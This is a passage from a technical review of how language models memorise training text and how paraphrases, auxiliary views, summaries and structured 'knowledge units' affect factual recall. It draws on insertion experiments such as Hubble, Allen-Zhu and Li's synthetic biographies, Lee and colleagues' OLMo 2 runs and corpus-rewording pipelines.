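Near-copies can still spoil the comparison. One of the inserted tests, ELLie, has groups of items that share an opening sentence, and random assignment put some items from a group into the training data and left others out. Models trained without the inserts scored near zero on ELLie, but models trained with them scored above 50 per cent even on items the researchers had never inserted. The researchers concluded that they could not use ELLie to study the effect of corpus size.

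### The wording a model has seen

The paraphrase test isolates memory for wording. The researchers inserted one sentence, chosen at random, from each pair of paraphrases, then checked which of the two the trained model gave the higher probability. A model that had learned only the meaning would give the inserted sentence the higher probability about half the time. One sentence in a pair may be easier to predict, but because the choice was random, this averages out across pairs.

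Models began to assign higher probability to the inserted wording after as few as four repetitions, but they needed more before they could reproduce any of it. For the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, four repetitions of a Wikipedia passage measurably lowered its loss, but a difference in exact completion appeared only at 16.

None of this shows whether the model can use the facts. The invented biographies test that more directly. Each one gives a person's nationality, birthplace, university, date of birth, email address, occupation and a random identification code. The researchers asked for one of these details in two main ways, giving the model either the rest of the biography as it had read it or only the person's name. The same 8-billion-parameter model was almost always right after 16 repetitions when it had the surrounding text, but did much worse with only the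 name. The difference was clearest for the identification code, which models had stored but could write out only after the full text that preceded it in training, not from the name alone.

The team then trained two more models, with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, on biographies, using a new paraphrase for each repetition but keeping every detail. When the prompt supplied the rest of the original biography, the 8-billion-parameter model chose the right detail 89 per cent of the time, compared with 100 per cent for the model trained on exact copies. When the prompt gave only the name, the model trained on paraphrases did better at high repetition counts. This fits the idea that exact copies tie a fact to its surrounding words, while varied wording makes the fact easier to recall from other prompts.

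The advantage did not extend to every test. The 1-billion-parameter model trained on paraphrases could not produce the details unaided. Both models had also trained on paraphrased MMLU questions with their answers, but scored no better than chance on the originals. The researchers suspect that including a handful of test items in pretraining leads only to memorisation.

Memorising wording can make a model less accurate. Each item in the commonsense test WinoGrande has a twin that differs slightly and has the opposite answer. After training on one item of a pair, models did worse on its twin than on items that were new to them. Accuracy also fell as the number of repetitions rose when the researchers inserted items as multiple-choice questions but tested them as sentences with a blank to fill.

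As in FictionalQA, some of what the models learned was style. Compared with models trained without the inserted biographies, models trained with them gave higher probabilities to unseen biographies, evidently because they had learned the template.

### Dilution, order and model size

The models trained on 500 billion tokens memorised less than those trained on 100 billion when the number of repetitions was the same. The *Hubble* team calls this dilution. How much a model memorises depends on how often a text appears relative to the size of the corpus, so a count such as 16 repetitions means little without the corpus size.

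Memorisation also depended on when the inserts appeared in training. In six further runs with 1-billion-parameter models, the inserts appeared during only part of the training. The finished model had not memorised them if they appeared in the first quarter, but if they appeared in the last quarter, it memorised more than a model trained on them throughout. Tests during training showed that memorisation rose while the inserts were appearing and faded afterwards. The larger models also needed fewer repetitions than the smaller ones to memorise the inserts.

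These results limit how far one can generalise from FictionalQA, which tested its models while they were still being trained on the fiction. The models might have lost some of what they had learned if training had continued on web text alone. The same results also mean that a comparison between original and reworded text is fair only if both versions appear equally often, at the same stage of training and in a corpus of the same size.

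### From inserts to ordinary pretraining

Inserting invented facts into the training data can show how repetition, wording or timing affects a model on average, because the researcher controls each of them. It is less clear how well the results apply to ordinary pretraining, where any one fact makes up a tiny share of the data. Kirchenbauer and colleagues leave open whether their fiction would have any visible effect if it made up 0.0005 per cent of the training data instead of 5 per cent.

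In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) trained a model of about 1.5 billion parameters from scratch on 210 billion tokens. Into the training data they inserted paraphrases of four of the invented texts from Chang and colleagues' work, drawn from a pool of 10,000 per text. Every 1,000 steps, a program measured the probability the model assigned to the right answers to questions about the texts, then raised or lowered the number of paraphrases in the next stretch of training. By the end, the model answered 25 per cent of the questions correctly.

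The inserts came to 26 million tokens, or 0.012 per cent of the training data, about a four-hundredth of the share in FictionalQA. So a model can learn invented facts when they are a very small part of its training data. But the inserts still included about 6.5 million tokens for each text, far more than most obscure facts get in a real corpus. These figures are also only a rough guide to how much text a model needs, because the insertion rate kept changing and, as Bordt and Pawelczyk point out, paraphrases written by a small model may teach less than natural text.

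In the same training run, Bordt and Pawelczyk removed 1,000 sequences from the training data, and the model still completed 74.4 per cent of them word for word, probably because the corpus contained near-copies and some of the text was easy to predict. Using an invented event avoids most of this problem with real text, since the researcher wrote everything that mentions the event.

Inserts are a poorer guide to which natural passages a model will memorise. In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) studied passages that the Pythia models had memorised from their ordinary training data, including some that appeared five times or fewer. They simulated training steps to estimate how the rest of the data affected the memory of each passage. For passages with many copies, other training tended to undo the memory,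 so the model needed repeated exposure to keep it. For rare passages, other training had little effect on average, so a few exposures could be enough. The study used only 32 passages of each kind per model, so this explanation is tentative.

In *Hubble*, by contrast, standard methods could barely distinguish passages inserted once from passages never inserted. The two findings are compatible, because Eichin and colleagues started with passages they already knew the model had memorised, and these may be very unusual. An average over random inserts can easily miss such passages, so a developer who needs to know whether a model has memorised a particular page has to test that page.

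## Experiments that compare repeated text with reworded text

A faithful paraphrase adds no facts to its source, so if a model learns more from ten paraphrases of a page than from ten copies, the gain must come from how it stores what it reads. But rewording might only stop the model from memorising one exact version, without making the facts easier to use. A researcher can test this by training two models on the same amount of text about the same facts, varying the wording for only one, and then asking both models questions in new wording. Two well-known experiments of this kind seem to contradict each other, and a later one offers an explanation.

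### One biography or five

Allen-Zhu and Li invented 100,000 people and gave each six details: date of birth, birth city, university, subject, employer and the employer's city. A program wrote a six-sentence biography for each person, with one detail per sentence, picking each sentence from about 50 templates. The researchers trained small models from scratch on these biographies alone. They then fine-tuned each model (trained it further on examples of a task) with questions and answers about half the people, and asked it the same questions about the other half. The model had been trained on the second half's biographies but not on questions about them, so it could answer only by using a stored fact in new wording.

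| What the model read about each person | Right answers about the second half |
|---|---|
| One biography | 9.7% |
| Five biographies in different words, details in the same order | 41% |
| One set of sentences in five different orders | 70% |
| Five biographies in different words and different orders | 96.6% |

Every row used the same amount of training, which works out at roughly 540 passes per person, so a model was trained on either one text 540 times or five texts about 108 times each. The model with one biography per person memorised the text almost perfectly, predicting the next token of the details correctly more than 99 per cent of the time. A model more than five times as large, trained on each biography 1,350 times, still could not answer the questions.

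New wording alone raised the score from 9.7 to 41 per cent. Changing the order of the sentences as well raised it to 96.6 per cent, though people often cite the whole rise as the effect of paraphrasing. The distinction matters in practice because a program that paraphrases a document one paragraph at a time keeps the facts in the same order.

### Where the model stores a fact

To see why order matters, Allen-Zhu and Li froze each trained model, fed it biographies and trained a simple classifier to read each person's details from the model's internal state at six points in the text. When the model had been trained on one biography per person, the classifier could name the employer only about 2 per cent of the time until the word just before the employer's name, where its accuracy rose to almost 100 per cent. When the model had been trained on five reworded and reordered biographies per person,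 the classifier was almost always right at the first of the six points, before any of the details had appeared.

The difference comes from how the model can lower its loss. In a fixed text, the employer always follows the same name, birthday, birth city, university and subject, so the model can learn either that Anya works at Meta or that whoever was born on 2 October 1996 and studied communications at MIT works at Meta. Both predict the next word equally well, but only the first helps with a question that gives just her name. When the order varies, the name is the only clue that always comes before the employer. Rewording the sentences without moving them removes the clues in the phrasing but leaves the earlier details in place, which would explain the intermediate score of 41 per cent.

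In this experiment, rewording removed the original wording and also changed what the model associated each fact with, and the facts became usable. *Hubble* found the same weakness with identification codes, which a model could write out only after the full text that had preceded them in training.

However, not every text needs several versions. Allen-Zhu and Li added a second group of 100,000 people, each with five reworded and reordered biographies, to the pretraining data. Accuracy on the original people, who still had one biography each with its sentences in random order, rose from 4.4 to 86.8 per cent. Adding Wikipedia articles and books instead did not have this effect. The model seems to have learned from the varied biographies how to store facts of that kind, and then stored the other people's details in the same way. Rewording part of a corpus might therefore improve recall of similar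 text in the rest. Accuracy also improved when questions and answers about half of the people were included in pretraining rather than saved for fine-tuning. A model with one biography per person then correctly answered 86.6 per cent of the questions about the other half.

Wu, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, argue that even rote repetition can leave usable knowledge. They had eight language models memorise pairs of subjects and objects joined by a meaningless token, then fine-tuned the models on a small set of meaningful prompts. The models could generalise the memorised pairs to those prompts. The format may explain the apparent contradiction with Allen-Zhu and Li, whose fine-tuning came too late to help. Only a meaningless token separates the subject from the object, so the model has little besides the subject to attach the fact to. There is a hint of this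 in Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies too. When each person had one biography, the model did best on the date of birth, which always came straight after the name, and got 33 per cent of those dates right.

### Copies that teach faster and fade faster

Chang and colleagues got a different result when they inserted copies or paraphrases of invented passages into the pretraining of OLMo 7B. They made ten insertions, 100 steps apart, then continued training on ordinary text. They measured the log probability the model gave to the final phrase of a test sentence.

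Copies produced larger immediate gains than paraphrases on every kind of test sentence. This is unsurprising for sentences in the original wording, but copies also did better on reworded sentences and on statements that combined several parts of a passage. At this stage, paraphrasing had therefore weakened factual learning as well as verbatim memorisation.

The gains from copies also faded faster, and about 1,000 steps after the last insertion the two groups had reached similar levels. Chang and colleagues found that the share of the gain that a model retains falls in a straight line against the logarithm of the number of steps since its peak:

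loss of retained gain ≈ a × log(later step / earlier step)

For statements that combined several sentences, *a* was 0.20 after copies and 0.15 after paraphrases in a model that had already trained on 500 billion tokens. At these rates, the model would lose about 40 per cent of its peak gain between step 10 and step 1,000 after copies, and about 30 per cent after paraphrases. In a model that had trained on 1.5 trillion tokens, however, the gain on the same statements faded slightly faster after paraphrases (0.19) than after copies (0.16).

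Each condition also used its own set of 40 invented passages, so some of the difference between copies and paraphrases could come from one set being easier to learn. Because the researchers measured probabilities rather than written answers, it is unclear how many questions either model could have answered.

### Thirty-six documents new to the model

Lee and colleagues used real documents, twelve each from computer science, US appellate law and medicine. They searched OLMo 2's pretraining data for each title and for ten sentences from each document, and found no matches. They used GPT-4.1 to paraphrase the documents paragraph by paragraph, and GPT-5-mini to write the auxiliary views, which were blog posts, textbook chapters and question-and-answer pages.

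They then continued the pretraining of OLMo 2 base models with 1, 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters for 100 steps. Each batch contained text about the documents, with ordinary web text filling the rest. There were four main conditions:

| Condition | Text about the documents |
|---|---|
| Source | The original documents, repeated |
| Paraphrases | The originals and nine paraphrases of each, in rotation |
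| Paraphrases and views | The same rotation, plus a blog post, a textbook chapter and a question-and-answer page per document at every step |
| Views only | Auxiliary views without the originals or their paraphrases |

Every condition used the same number of document-related tokens, about 41 million. The originals total about 211,000 tokens, so the source condition repeated each document roughly 195 times. The paraphrase condition repeated each of the ten versions about 20 times. This material made up about 39 per cent of training tokens in the main experiments, a far larger share than any 36 documents would have in ordinary pretraining.

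For testing, GPT-5.4 wrote 6,435 factual fill-in questions, each based on a single sentence, and 430 inference questions. The score for a fill-in question is the log probability of the exact answer phrase. Lee and colleagues also made multiple-choice versions (4,515 factual and 322 inference questions), scored by the share answered correctly.

Training the 32-billion-parameter model on paraphrases and views together gave higher scores on every measure than training it on the source text or on paraphrases alone, and training on views alone gave the best multiple-choice scores. The 1-billion-parameter model gained little from the views, but the advantage appeared at 7 billion parameters and grew with model size. In five other base models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, adding views to paraphrases raised factual multiple-choice scores by 1.2 to 3.3 percentage points and inference scores by 0.3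 to 5.9 points. The smaller inference gains are weak evidence by themselves, because there were only 322 inference questions and the standard error of a single score is nearly 3 points.

Training on a document 195 times might harm the model, which would make the views look better than they are. Lee and colleagues therefore repeated the 7-billion-parameter experiment without the extra repetition. The model answered 38.0 per cent of the factual multiple-choice questions correctly when trained on the source text, 38.9 with paraphrases, 39.2 with paraphrases and views, and 39.9 with views alone. The order was the same as before, but adding views to the paraphrases now raised the score by only 0.3 points, or about 14 questions. Heavy repetition may account for part of the larger gaps in the other runs, although this version also used fewer auxiliary tokens.

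### Overfitting and batch size

In a smaller experiment on six of the documents, using batches of 64 sequences, the 7-billion-parameter model improved on inference questions for about 20 exposures to the original text and then got sharply worse. With nine paraphrases in the rotation, it kept improving for about 40 exposures.

In a small batch, the repeated document makes up much of every update to the model's parameters. Once the model can predict the document from its exact wording, further updates fit that wording more tightly and make the model worse at using the facts in other ways. Paraphrases delay this because each version is repeated less often. With ten versions in rotation, the model has trained on each one only four times after forty exposures.

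A large batch has a similar effect, because ordinary text then contributes more to each update and counteracts the overfitting. At a batch size of 256, training on the source text worked almost as well as training on the paraphrases for inference questions. For factual questions, it worked better in the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models. Lee and colleagues suggest that the extra ordinary text also weakens what the model learns from each paraphrase.

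They use this to explain why the two earlier experiments got different results. Allen-Zhu and Li trained on batches of 96 sequences of 512 tokens, about 49,000 tokens in total, all from biographies. Chang and colleagues used batches of 2,048 sequences of 2,048 tokens, about 85 times as much text, nearly all of it unrelated to the invented passages. Paraphrasing helped in the first experiment, where overfitting was a serious danger, but not in the second, where the danger was slight.

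The explanation is plausible, but the studies also differed in how often the models read the material. Allen-Zhu and Li's models read about each person some 540 times, while Chang and colleagues inserted each passage only ten times. In Lee and colleagues' small-batch run, the source text began to do harm at twenty exposures. Chang and colleagues also repeated their experiment with a batch size of 128. Forgetting became faster overall, and the advantage of paraphrases largely disappeared. For reworded test sentences, *a* was 0.32 after paraphrases and 0.29 after copies. If a small batch were enough to make paraphrasing help, paraphrases should have done better than copies in this run. The number of readings probably matters at least as much as batch size. Whichever matters more, paraphrasing should help most when a developer trains many times over on a small specialist collection with little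 else mixed in.

In *Latent Paraphrasing*, Kang, Hwang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model for 12 epochs on short documents. Adding paraphrases raised the share of exactly right answers from 66.3 to 68.5 per cent on one question set, from 82.1 to 85.5 on a second, and from 62.6 to 64.9 on a third. The runs with paraphrases used ten times as much additional data, so these comparisons did not hold the amount of text equal.

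As a substitute for paraphrasing, they also trained small added modules to disturb the model's early layers in roughly the way a change of wording would, using up to 1,000 sentences about other facts. Fine-tuning on the original documents with these modules in place gave 72.5, 84.5 and 68.4 per cent, better than paraphrases on two of the three sets, even though those models were never trained on paraphrases of the documents. This suggests that much of the benefit of paraphrasing in fine-tuning comes from preventing the model from relying on exact wording, and that the particular sentences in the paraphrases matter less.

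### Why auxiliary views may teach more

An auxiliary view changes more than the wording. A textbook chapter explains why a result holds, and a question-and-answer page presents a fact as the reply to someone's confusion. Lee and colleagues conjecture that such reformulations give the model a more general representation of the material, which makes individual facts easier to recall. Allen-Zhu and Li's results suggest a simpler mechanism that may also contribute. GPT-4.1 paraphrased the documents one paragraph at a time, so the facts stayed in their original order. The views reorganised the facts, so the same fact appeared after many different lead-ins.

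The reason small models do not benefit is less clear. Training on paraphrases and views changed the middle and final layers of the 7-billion-parameter model more than training on the source text did, and changed its upper-middle layers less. The 1-billion-parameter model showed no such pattern. This difference fits the idea that larger models can combine several accounts of the same material, but it doesn't show that the changes in those layers cause the better scores.

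The views might instead have helped by adding knowledge from the model that wrote them. To test this, Lee and colleagues generated views with eleven combinations of model and reasoning setting. Training on these views gave scores of 38.5 to 40.5 per cent on factual multiple-choice questions, compared with 37.7 per cent for paraphrases. The highest score came from views written by gpt-oss-20B, which had the least knowledge of the subjects before it was given the documents. A model therefore seems able to write useful views without expertise in the subject, as long as it can explain the text it is given.

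The inference scores need more caution, because an explanation may contain the conclusion that a question asks for. Lee and colleagues illustrate their method with a paper on a training technique called DPO. Their sample inference question asks which compute-intensive quantity DPO no longer has to estimate, and the answer is "the partition function". Their sample textbook passage explains that this function cancels out, which makes the unknown quantity that caused the difficulty irrelevant. A model that remembers the passage has very little left to infer. Some of the gain on inference questions may therefore come from memorising conclusions that the source left for the reader to draw.

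### How the test picks the winner

The choice of test matters most in the experiment closest to real pretraining. Lee and colleagues resumed OLMo 2 7B from a late checkpoint, with its original data stream and learning-rate schedule and a batch size of 1,024, and inserted the documents for 100 steps. These were the results at the end:

| Training text | Factual fill-in (log probability) | Inference fill-in (log probability) | Factual multiple choice | Inference multiple choice |
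|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before insertion) | −16.30 | −14.79 | 34.3% | 41.3% |
| Source | −10.00 | −12.85 | 37.2% | 42.1% |
| Paraphrases | −10.33 | −12.53 | 37.5% | 41.7% |
| Paraphrases and views | −9.56 | −10.82 | 40.3% | 49.2% |
| Views only | −11.99 | −10.62 | 42.3% | 50.9% |

On factual fill-in questions, the model trained on the source text gave the exact answer phrase an average log probability 1.99 higher than the model trained on views alone did. In natural logarithms, that means about seven times as much probability (e^1.99 ≈ 7.3), taking the geometric average over questions. On factual multiple choice, the model trained on views alone answered about 230 more of the 4,515 questions correctly, a difference of 5.1 percentage points. A researcher who used only the fill-in test would therefore conclude that the original documents teach facts better than explanations of them, but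 would conclude the opposite from multiple choice alone.

The two tests can give different results for models that have learned a fact equally well. Suppose the blank is "Ruth Pickard replaced the timber piers with ___". A model trained on copies of the original sentence might give "steel" a probability of 0.6. A model trained on several accounts of the bridge might give "steel" 0.15 and spread most of the rest over "new steel supports" and "metal ones". The second model's log probability for "steel" is much lower, −1.9 against −0.5, though it has learned the fact just as well. If the options are steel, stone, brick and concrete, both models choose steel.

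Averaging can widen the gap between log-probability and multiple-choice scores. If a model raises the probability of a correct answer from one in a billion to one in a million, the answer's natural log probability rises by 6.9, so a single question can have a large effect on the average. Multiple-choice accuracy doesn't change if the model still chooses a wrong option, and every question counts equally towards it.

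Shared wording is thus a likely reason for the source text's lead on fill-in questions, and Lee and colleagues' check on overlap supports it. They counted how many of the exact answer phrases appeared in each kind of text:

| Text | Factual answers present | Inference answers present |
|---|---|---|
| Source | 70% | 51% |
| Paraphrases (any of 49 per document) | 60% | 56% |
| Auxiliary views | 33% | 51% |

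The source text contained more than twice as many of the factual answers as the views did, and about three and a half times as many per thousand tokens. A model trained on the source therefore had far more practice at producing the phrases that count as correct on the fill-in test. Shared answer phrases are a poor explanation for the views' lead on factual multiple choice, since the views contained fewer of them. These counts are less helpful for ruling out that explanation on inference questions, where the views contained as many answer phrases as the source.

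The check also covers only the answers. GPT-5.4 wrote the questions and a related model wrote the views, so the two could share phrasing that counting answers would not detect. The eleven sets of views show a slight sign of this. Those written by OpenAI's models led to an average of 39.9 per cent on factual multiple choice, compared with 39.1 per cent for those written by other companies' models. But the views from other companies' models still led to higher scores than the paraphrases did, and some of those models wrote much less text, which also tended to lower the score.

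The run that combined paraphrases and views is better evidence that views help with facts. It used the originals and their paraphrases only about half as often as the paraphrase run did, yet it had the highest factual fill-in score of any run. If shared wording alone explained the scores, replacing some of that text with views should have lowered this one.

It is uncertain how far this extends to ordinary pretraining. The run lasted 100 steps, late in the model's training, and the documents came from only three fields. Nearly all the views were synthetic. Human-written blog posts and explanations gave similar results, but Lee and colleagues tested them on just two documents. They also measured the scores while they were still adding the inserts, so the results do not show how much the model would have kept after further training on other text.

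### What later training leaves

O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, tested retention, though in fine-tuning with one example per batch. They taught a 4-billion-parameter model twenty invented facts in sequence, using either one repeated statement or 24 varied examples for each fact. After the last fact, the model trained on repeated statements correctly answered 1 per cent of the questions about the earlier facts, compared with 46 per cent for the model trained on varied examples.

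The natural reading is that a fact learned in many forms is harder to forget. O'Neill and colleagues tested this by training a model on one fact in either way and then on ten further facts in either way. These are the shares of questions about the original fact that it could still answer:

| Original fact | Ten later facts repeated | Ten later facts varied |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated | 9.0% | 47.8% |
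| Varied | 7.8% | 44.2% |

The result depended on how the model learned the later facts, with no clear effect from how it had learned the original one. Training on repeats of a single statement seems to damage the model's ability to use what it already knows, so varied text may do more to preserve the model's other knowledge than to preserve the fact it describes.

Here, too, the two kinds of measurement gave conflicting results. In 54 cases from the run with repeated statements, the model failed every question about an earlier fact but still gave a plain statement of that fact a raised log probability. The median case kept 69 per cent of the original increase.

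## Rewording a whole training corpus: paraphrases, summaries and structured facts

Lee and colleagues reworded 36 documents with strong commercial models. But a pretraining corpus has billions of pages, so developers usually use a much smaller model and read almost none of its output. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) describes FinePhrase, an open dataset of 1.35 billion reworded samples.

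Most developers reword a corpus to get more training out of a limited supply of good text. Less verbatim recall is at best a side effect, and many recipes counteract it by keeping the original text in the training data.

### The rewriting procedure

Recipes differ in detail, but a full one has seven steps:

1. **Split the documents.** Maini, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *Rephrasing the Web*, limited each passage to 300 tokens because their rewriting model often lost information when given more.
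2. **Prompt a model for a style.** For their main paraphrase style, Maini and colleagues asked for "high-quality English language as in sentences on Wikipedia".
3. **Carry context between the pieces.** A passage that begins "She replaced them in 1930" makes no sense without the one before it. The pipeline in *Kimi K2* (2025), a technical report on a model with about a trillion parameters, cuts long texts into 256-token pieces, rewrites them in order with the earlier text as context, and joins the results.
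4. **Clean the output.** Rewriting models often start with a remark such as "Here's a paraphrase", which a program has to remove.
5. **Check fidelity,** meaning whether the new text keeps the meaning of the old.
6. **Measure overlap with the source,** for instance by counting the runs of several words that the two texts share. A developer who only wants more training text can skip this step, but one who wants the original wording gone cannot.
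7. **Mix with original text.** Maini and colleagues used equal amounts of each, so that the model would also learn to cope with the typos and clutter of real web pages.

The last step puts the original sentences back into training, so a right answer in their wording could again reflect either memorisation or generalisation. But when Niklaus and colleagues trained models on reworded text with and without the originals, the mixture gave higher benchmark scores for all four formats they compared. With text rewritten as tutorials, the average score was 14.3 for the mixture and 12.3 for rewordings alone.

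### Paraphrases

*Rephrasing the Web* introduced this kind of rewording for general pretraining. Maini and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter model to reword C4, a filtered collection of web pages, in four styles: text simple enough for a toddler, text like Wikipedia's, terse and difficult text, and questions with answers. They then trained 1.3-billion-parameter models on 300 billion tokens and evaluated them on 13 standard tests.

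A model trained on 85 billion tokens of C4 averaged 47.4 per cent on the eight general tests and 43.1 on the five specialist ones. Doubling the supply of original text to 170 billion tokens made almost no difference (47.3 and 43.5). Adding question-and-answer rewordings to the first 85 billion raised the scores to 49.4 and 45.5. The researchers estimate that their method makes pretraining about three times as fast, but they say it cannot give a model new knowledge.

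Part of the gain probably comes from practice with the test format. In a smaller experiment, training on question-and-answer rewordings gave an average of 45.0 per cent on the specialist tests, compared with 40.8 per cent for Wikipedia-style paraphrases of the same web text. The tests consist of questions, and a question-and-answer page is closer to an auxiliary view than to a paraphrase.

Maini and colleagues also trained models on text in which a program had replaced words with synonyms or deleted words at random. These models predicted unseen text much worse than models trained on paraphrases. Kang and colleagues, by contrast, got much of the benefit of paraphrasing by disturbing a model's early layers, but they were fine-tuning on a few facts. Paraphrasing messy web pages for pretraining also tidies the text, whereas deleting words at random does not.

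*Kimi K2* compares repetition with rewording more directly. Starting from an early checkpoint of the model, the developers trained on Wikipedia text in three ways and tested the results on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions:

| Training text | Passes over each version | SimpleQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original text | 10 | 23.76% |
| One rewording | 10 | 27.39% |
| Ten rewordings | 1 | 28.94% |

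Varied wording within a run can account for only the last 1.6 points of the 5.2-point rise, and *Kimi K2* gives no margin of error. The second run scored 3.6 points higher than the first, though both had the same amount of variety, since each repeated a single version ten times. Something else must explain that larger gain. The rewriter may have stated the facts more clearly or added some of its own. The checkpoint may also have been trained on the original articles already, in which case a single rewording gave it a second version.

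The pipeline also rewrites each passage in sequence, so the facts stay in largely the same order. Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments with biographies suggest that this loses much of the benefit rewording could bring.

For the final training data, the developers reworded each large collection at most twice, rather than ten times, and turned mathematical documents into something like a student's notes. They said they did this to make each token more useful and avoid overfitting. SimpleQA measures whether a model can state a fact, so these scores do not show whether the model trained on rewordings could recite less of Wikipedia.

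### Efficiency or less recitation?

Later work has mostly kept the same aim. Yu and Xiong (2025), in *RePro*, wanted to recover usable text from web pages that developers would normally discard. *From Data to Device* (2026), which presents a small German model for phones, reworded pages with little educational value as textbook and blog passages. Models trained on the rewritten pages did about as well as models trained on pages that were better to begin with. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) retrains the rewriter whenever the main model stops improving, so that the next batch covers what that model has not yet learned. By November 2026, rewrites were ordinary enough that *K2-Horizon* (2026), the report on a family of open models, listed them as routine contents of two of its pretraining datasets.

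The developers of the open model Apertus did aim to reduce verbatim recall, but they used a different method. *Apertus* (2025) describes a "goldfish loss", which leaves selected tokens out of the loss during pretraining. Those tokens stay in the input, but the model is never trained to predict them from the exact words before them, so it is less able to reproduce the passage without a break. In tests on models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, this kept verbatim recall low. The method avoids the mistakes a rewriter could introduce, but the model is still trained on only one version of each text.

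Project Alexandria is the clearest case of rewording to remove an author's phrasing. It turns papers into structured facts rather than paraphrases.

### Summaries, and how to measure what they drop

Like a summary, a paraphrase often leaves things out, though not on purpose. Yu and Xiong found that a model prompted to paraphrase web pages tended to write shorter text that read like a summary, even though they had instructed it to keep factual details and examples.

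A drop in length can be the first sign that rewording has removed content. *From Data to Device* reduced its corpus from 83.9 billion tokens to 73.3 billion, a fall of 13 per cent, probably because the rewriter cut repetition and chat. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026), rewordings averaged 708 tokens, while documents in the source collection averaged 1,243. A difference that large is hard to explain as tidying. The set-up also capped each rewording at 1,024 tokens, so even a document of average length had to be shortened.

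But length cannot distinguish a lost advertisement from a lost date. Yu and Xiong used a more informative check. It takes the key points of the source and labels each one as supported, omitted or contradicted by the rewording. The bridge sentence has four:

| Key point | In "Ansley Bridge: in use since 1931, on steel piers" |
|---|---|
| The bridge opened in 1931 | Supported |
| It had steel piers when it opened | Supported |
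| It had timber piers before | Omitted |
| Ruth Pickard replaced them | Omitted |

The summary keeps half of the points. Had it given the date as 1913, the first would count as contradicted.

Yu and Xiong applied this to 30,000 samples of web text. Their rewriter kept 95 per cent of the key points and omitted up to 92 per cent fewer than two earlier methods that rely on prompting alone. One of those methods was the Wikipedia-style prompt from *Rephrasing the Web*. The largest model they tested, with 2.8 billion parameters, did slightly worse when trained on the originals plus paraphrases from that prompt than on the originals alone (34.0 against 35.4 on their main score). They suspect that the paraphrases were too uniform and strayed too far from the source.

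Another way to measure loss is to have a model answer questions with the source in front of it, then with only the summary, and then with neither. The last score is needed because a model can answer some questions from what it already knows or by guessing. The share of useful information that survives is then

share kept = (score with summary − score with no text) / (score with source − score with no text)

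If the three scores are 95 per cent with the source, 70 with the summary and 40 with nothing, the summary has kept 30/55, or 55 per cent, of what the source contributed. Dividing 70 by 95 would overstate this share as 74 per cent.

Both methods depend on which points or questions someone includes. Summaries lose rare details first, and the checklist may miss them too. Quotations are harder to reword safely. If a county history quotes Pickard on the state of the timber, a rewriter that keeps her words also keeps part of the original text. If it paraphrases inside the quotation marks, it attributes to her a remark she never made. If it reports her view without quoting her, the model cannot learn her exact words.

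### Structured facts

In *Project Alexandria*, Schuhmann, Rabby and colleagues (2025) propose converting research papers into "knowledge units", so that people and models can share the facts in them without the protected text. They argue that German and US copyright law protects an author's expression but not the facts, and that a simple paraphrase may stay too close to the original's structure and style.

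To build the units, a program cuts a paper into paragraphs of roughly 200 to 500 tokens. A language model, instructed not to copy the wording, then lists the entities in each paragraph, their attributes and the relationships between them. For a long paper, the prompt includes the previous ten units so that the model names things consistently. Each unit also has a short note on context and numerical fingerprints of the source sentences.

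Their example is a paragraph about an unorthodox theory of how the Moon's orbit has changed. In simplified form, part of the unit reads:

- **Earth–Moon system.** Evolution described by: dark matter field fluid model. Closest distance 4.5 billion years ago: 259,000 km. Distance relative to Roche's limit: far beyond.
- **Dark matter field fluid model.** Proposed at: a 2004 physics meeting. Predicts slowing rotation of: Mars.

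(Roche's limit is the distance within which the Earth's gravity would tear the Moon apart.) The figures and names remain, but the sentences that linked them into an argument are gone.

Schuhmann and colleagues report that the units preserve about 95 per cent of the facts. To test this, they had a strong model write three multiple-choice questions on each of 4,000 abstracts from four fields. Models then answered with no text, with the original abstract, or with only the unit. These are the results for Gemini 1.5 Flash, with the last column calculated from the formula above:

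| Field | No text | Original | Knowledge unit | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 42.3% | 97.2% | 93.4% | 93% |
| Computer science | 58.6% | 97.3% | 93.6% | 91% |
| Mathematics | 52.3% | 94.7% | 91.8% | 93% |
| Physics | 34.2% | 95.3% | 93.0% | 96% |

So 95 per cent is a fair, slightly generous figure for the better models. For Llama 3.1 8B, the weakest, the share kept was 75 to 83 per cent. On 200 full papers, where the researchers tested three models, the share ranged from 72 to 91 per cent. The questions were also mainly about definitions, numbers and specific claims, which are what a unit stores. Schuhmann and colleagues accept that proofs, laboratory procedures, tables and diagrams do not convert well.

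Most importantly, nobody trained a model on the units in this experiment. The models answered with the unit in their context. The test therefore shows that the units contain the facts and that a model can read them there, but not that a model trained on the units could later recall the facts without seeing them. Kirchenbauer and colleagues' poor results from training on fact sheets alone are a weak reason to doubt that it could.

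### The three forms in one training experiment

Niklaus and colleagues provide the closest thing to a comparison of all three forms in training. They had a rewriter with 1 billion parameters reword the same high-quality web text in different ways. For each form, they trained a new 1.2-billion-parameter model on 21 billion tokens, half reworded and half original, and averaged its scores on twelve tests:

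| Form of the reworded half | Average score |
|---|---|
| No rewording, original text only | 11.82 |
| Wikipedia-style paraphrase | 13.14 |
| Condensed version | 13.17 |
| Standalone summary | 13.01 |
| List of key facts | 13.11 |
| Questions and answers | 14.58 |
| Table followed by a question and answer | 14.83 |
| Mathematical word problem with a solution | 15.31 |

The paraphrase, the condensed version, the summary and the list scored within 0.2 points of each other. When the researchers repeated some runs with different random seeds, the scores varied by about that much or more, so the four can't be meaningfully ranked. All four scored higher than the text they came from but lower than DCLM, a better collection of ordinary web text, which scored 13.77 without rewording.

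The twelve tests do not show whether a summary teaches as many facts as a paraphrase, because they cover general knowledge, arithmetic and common sense rather than the particular pages that the rewriter summarised. In one of them, SQuAD, the model answers a question about a passage it is given. With a better rewriter, the table format with its attached question raised the SQuAD score by 18.7 points over DCLM. Niklaus and colleagues warn against confusing better training text with text that resembles the tests. On two tests of everyday common sense, the question-like formats did worse than DCLM.

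### What the rewriter gets wrong

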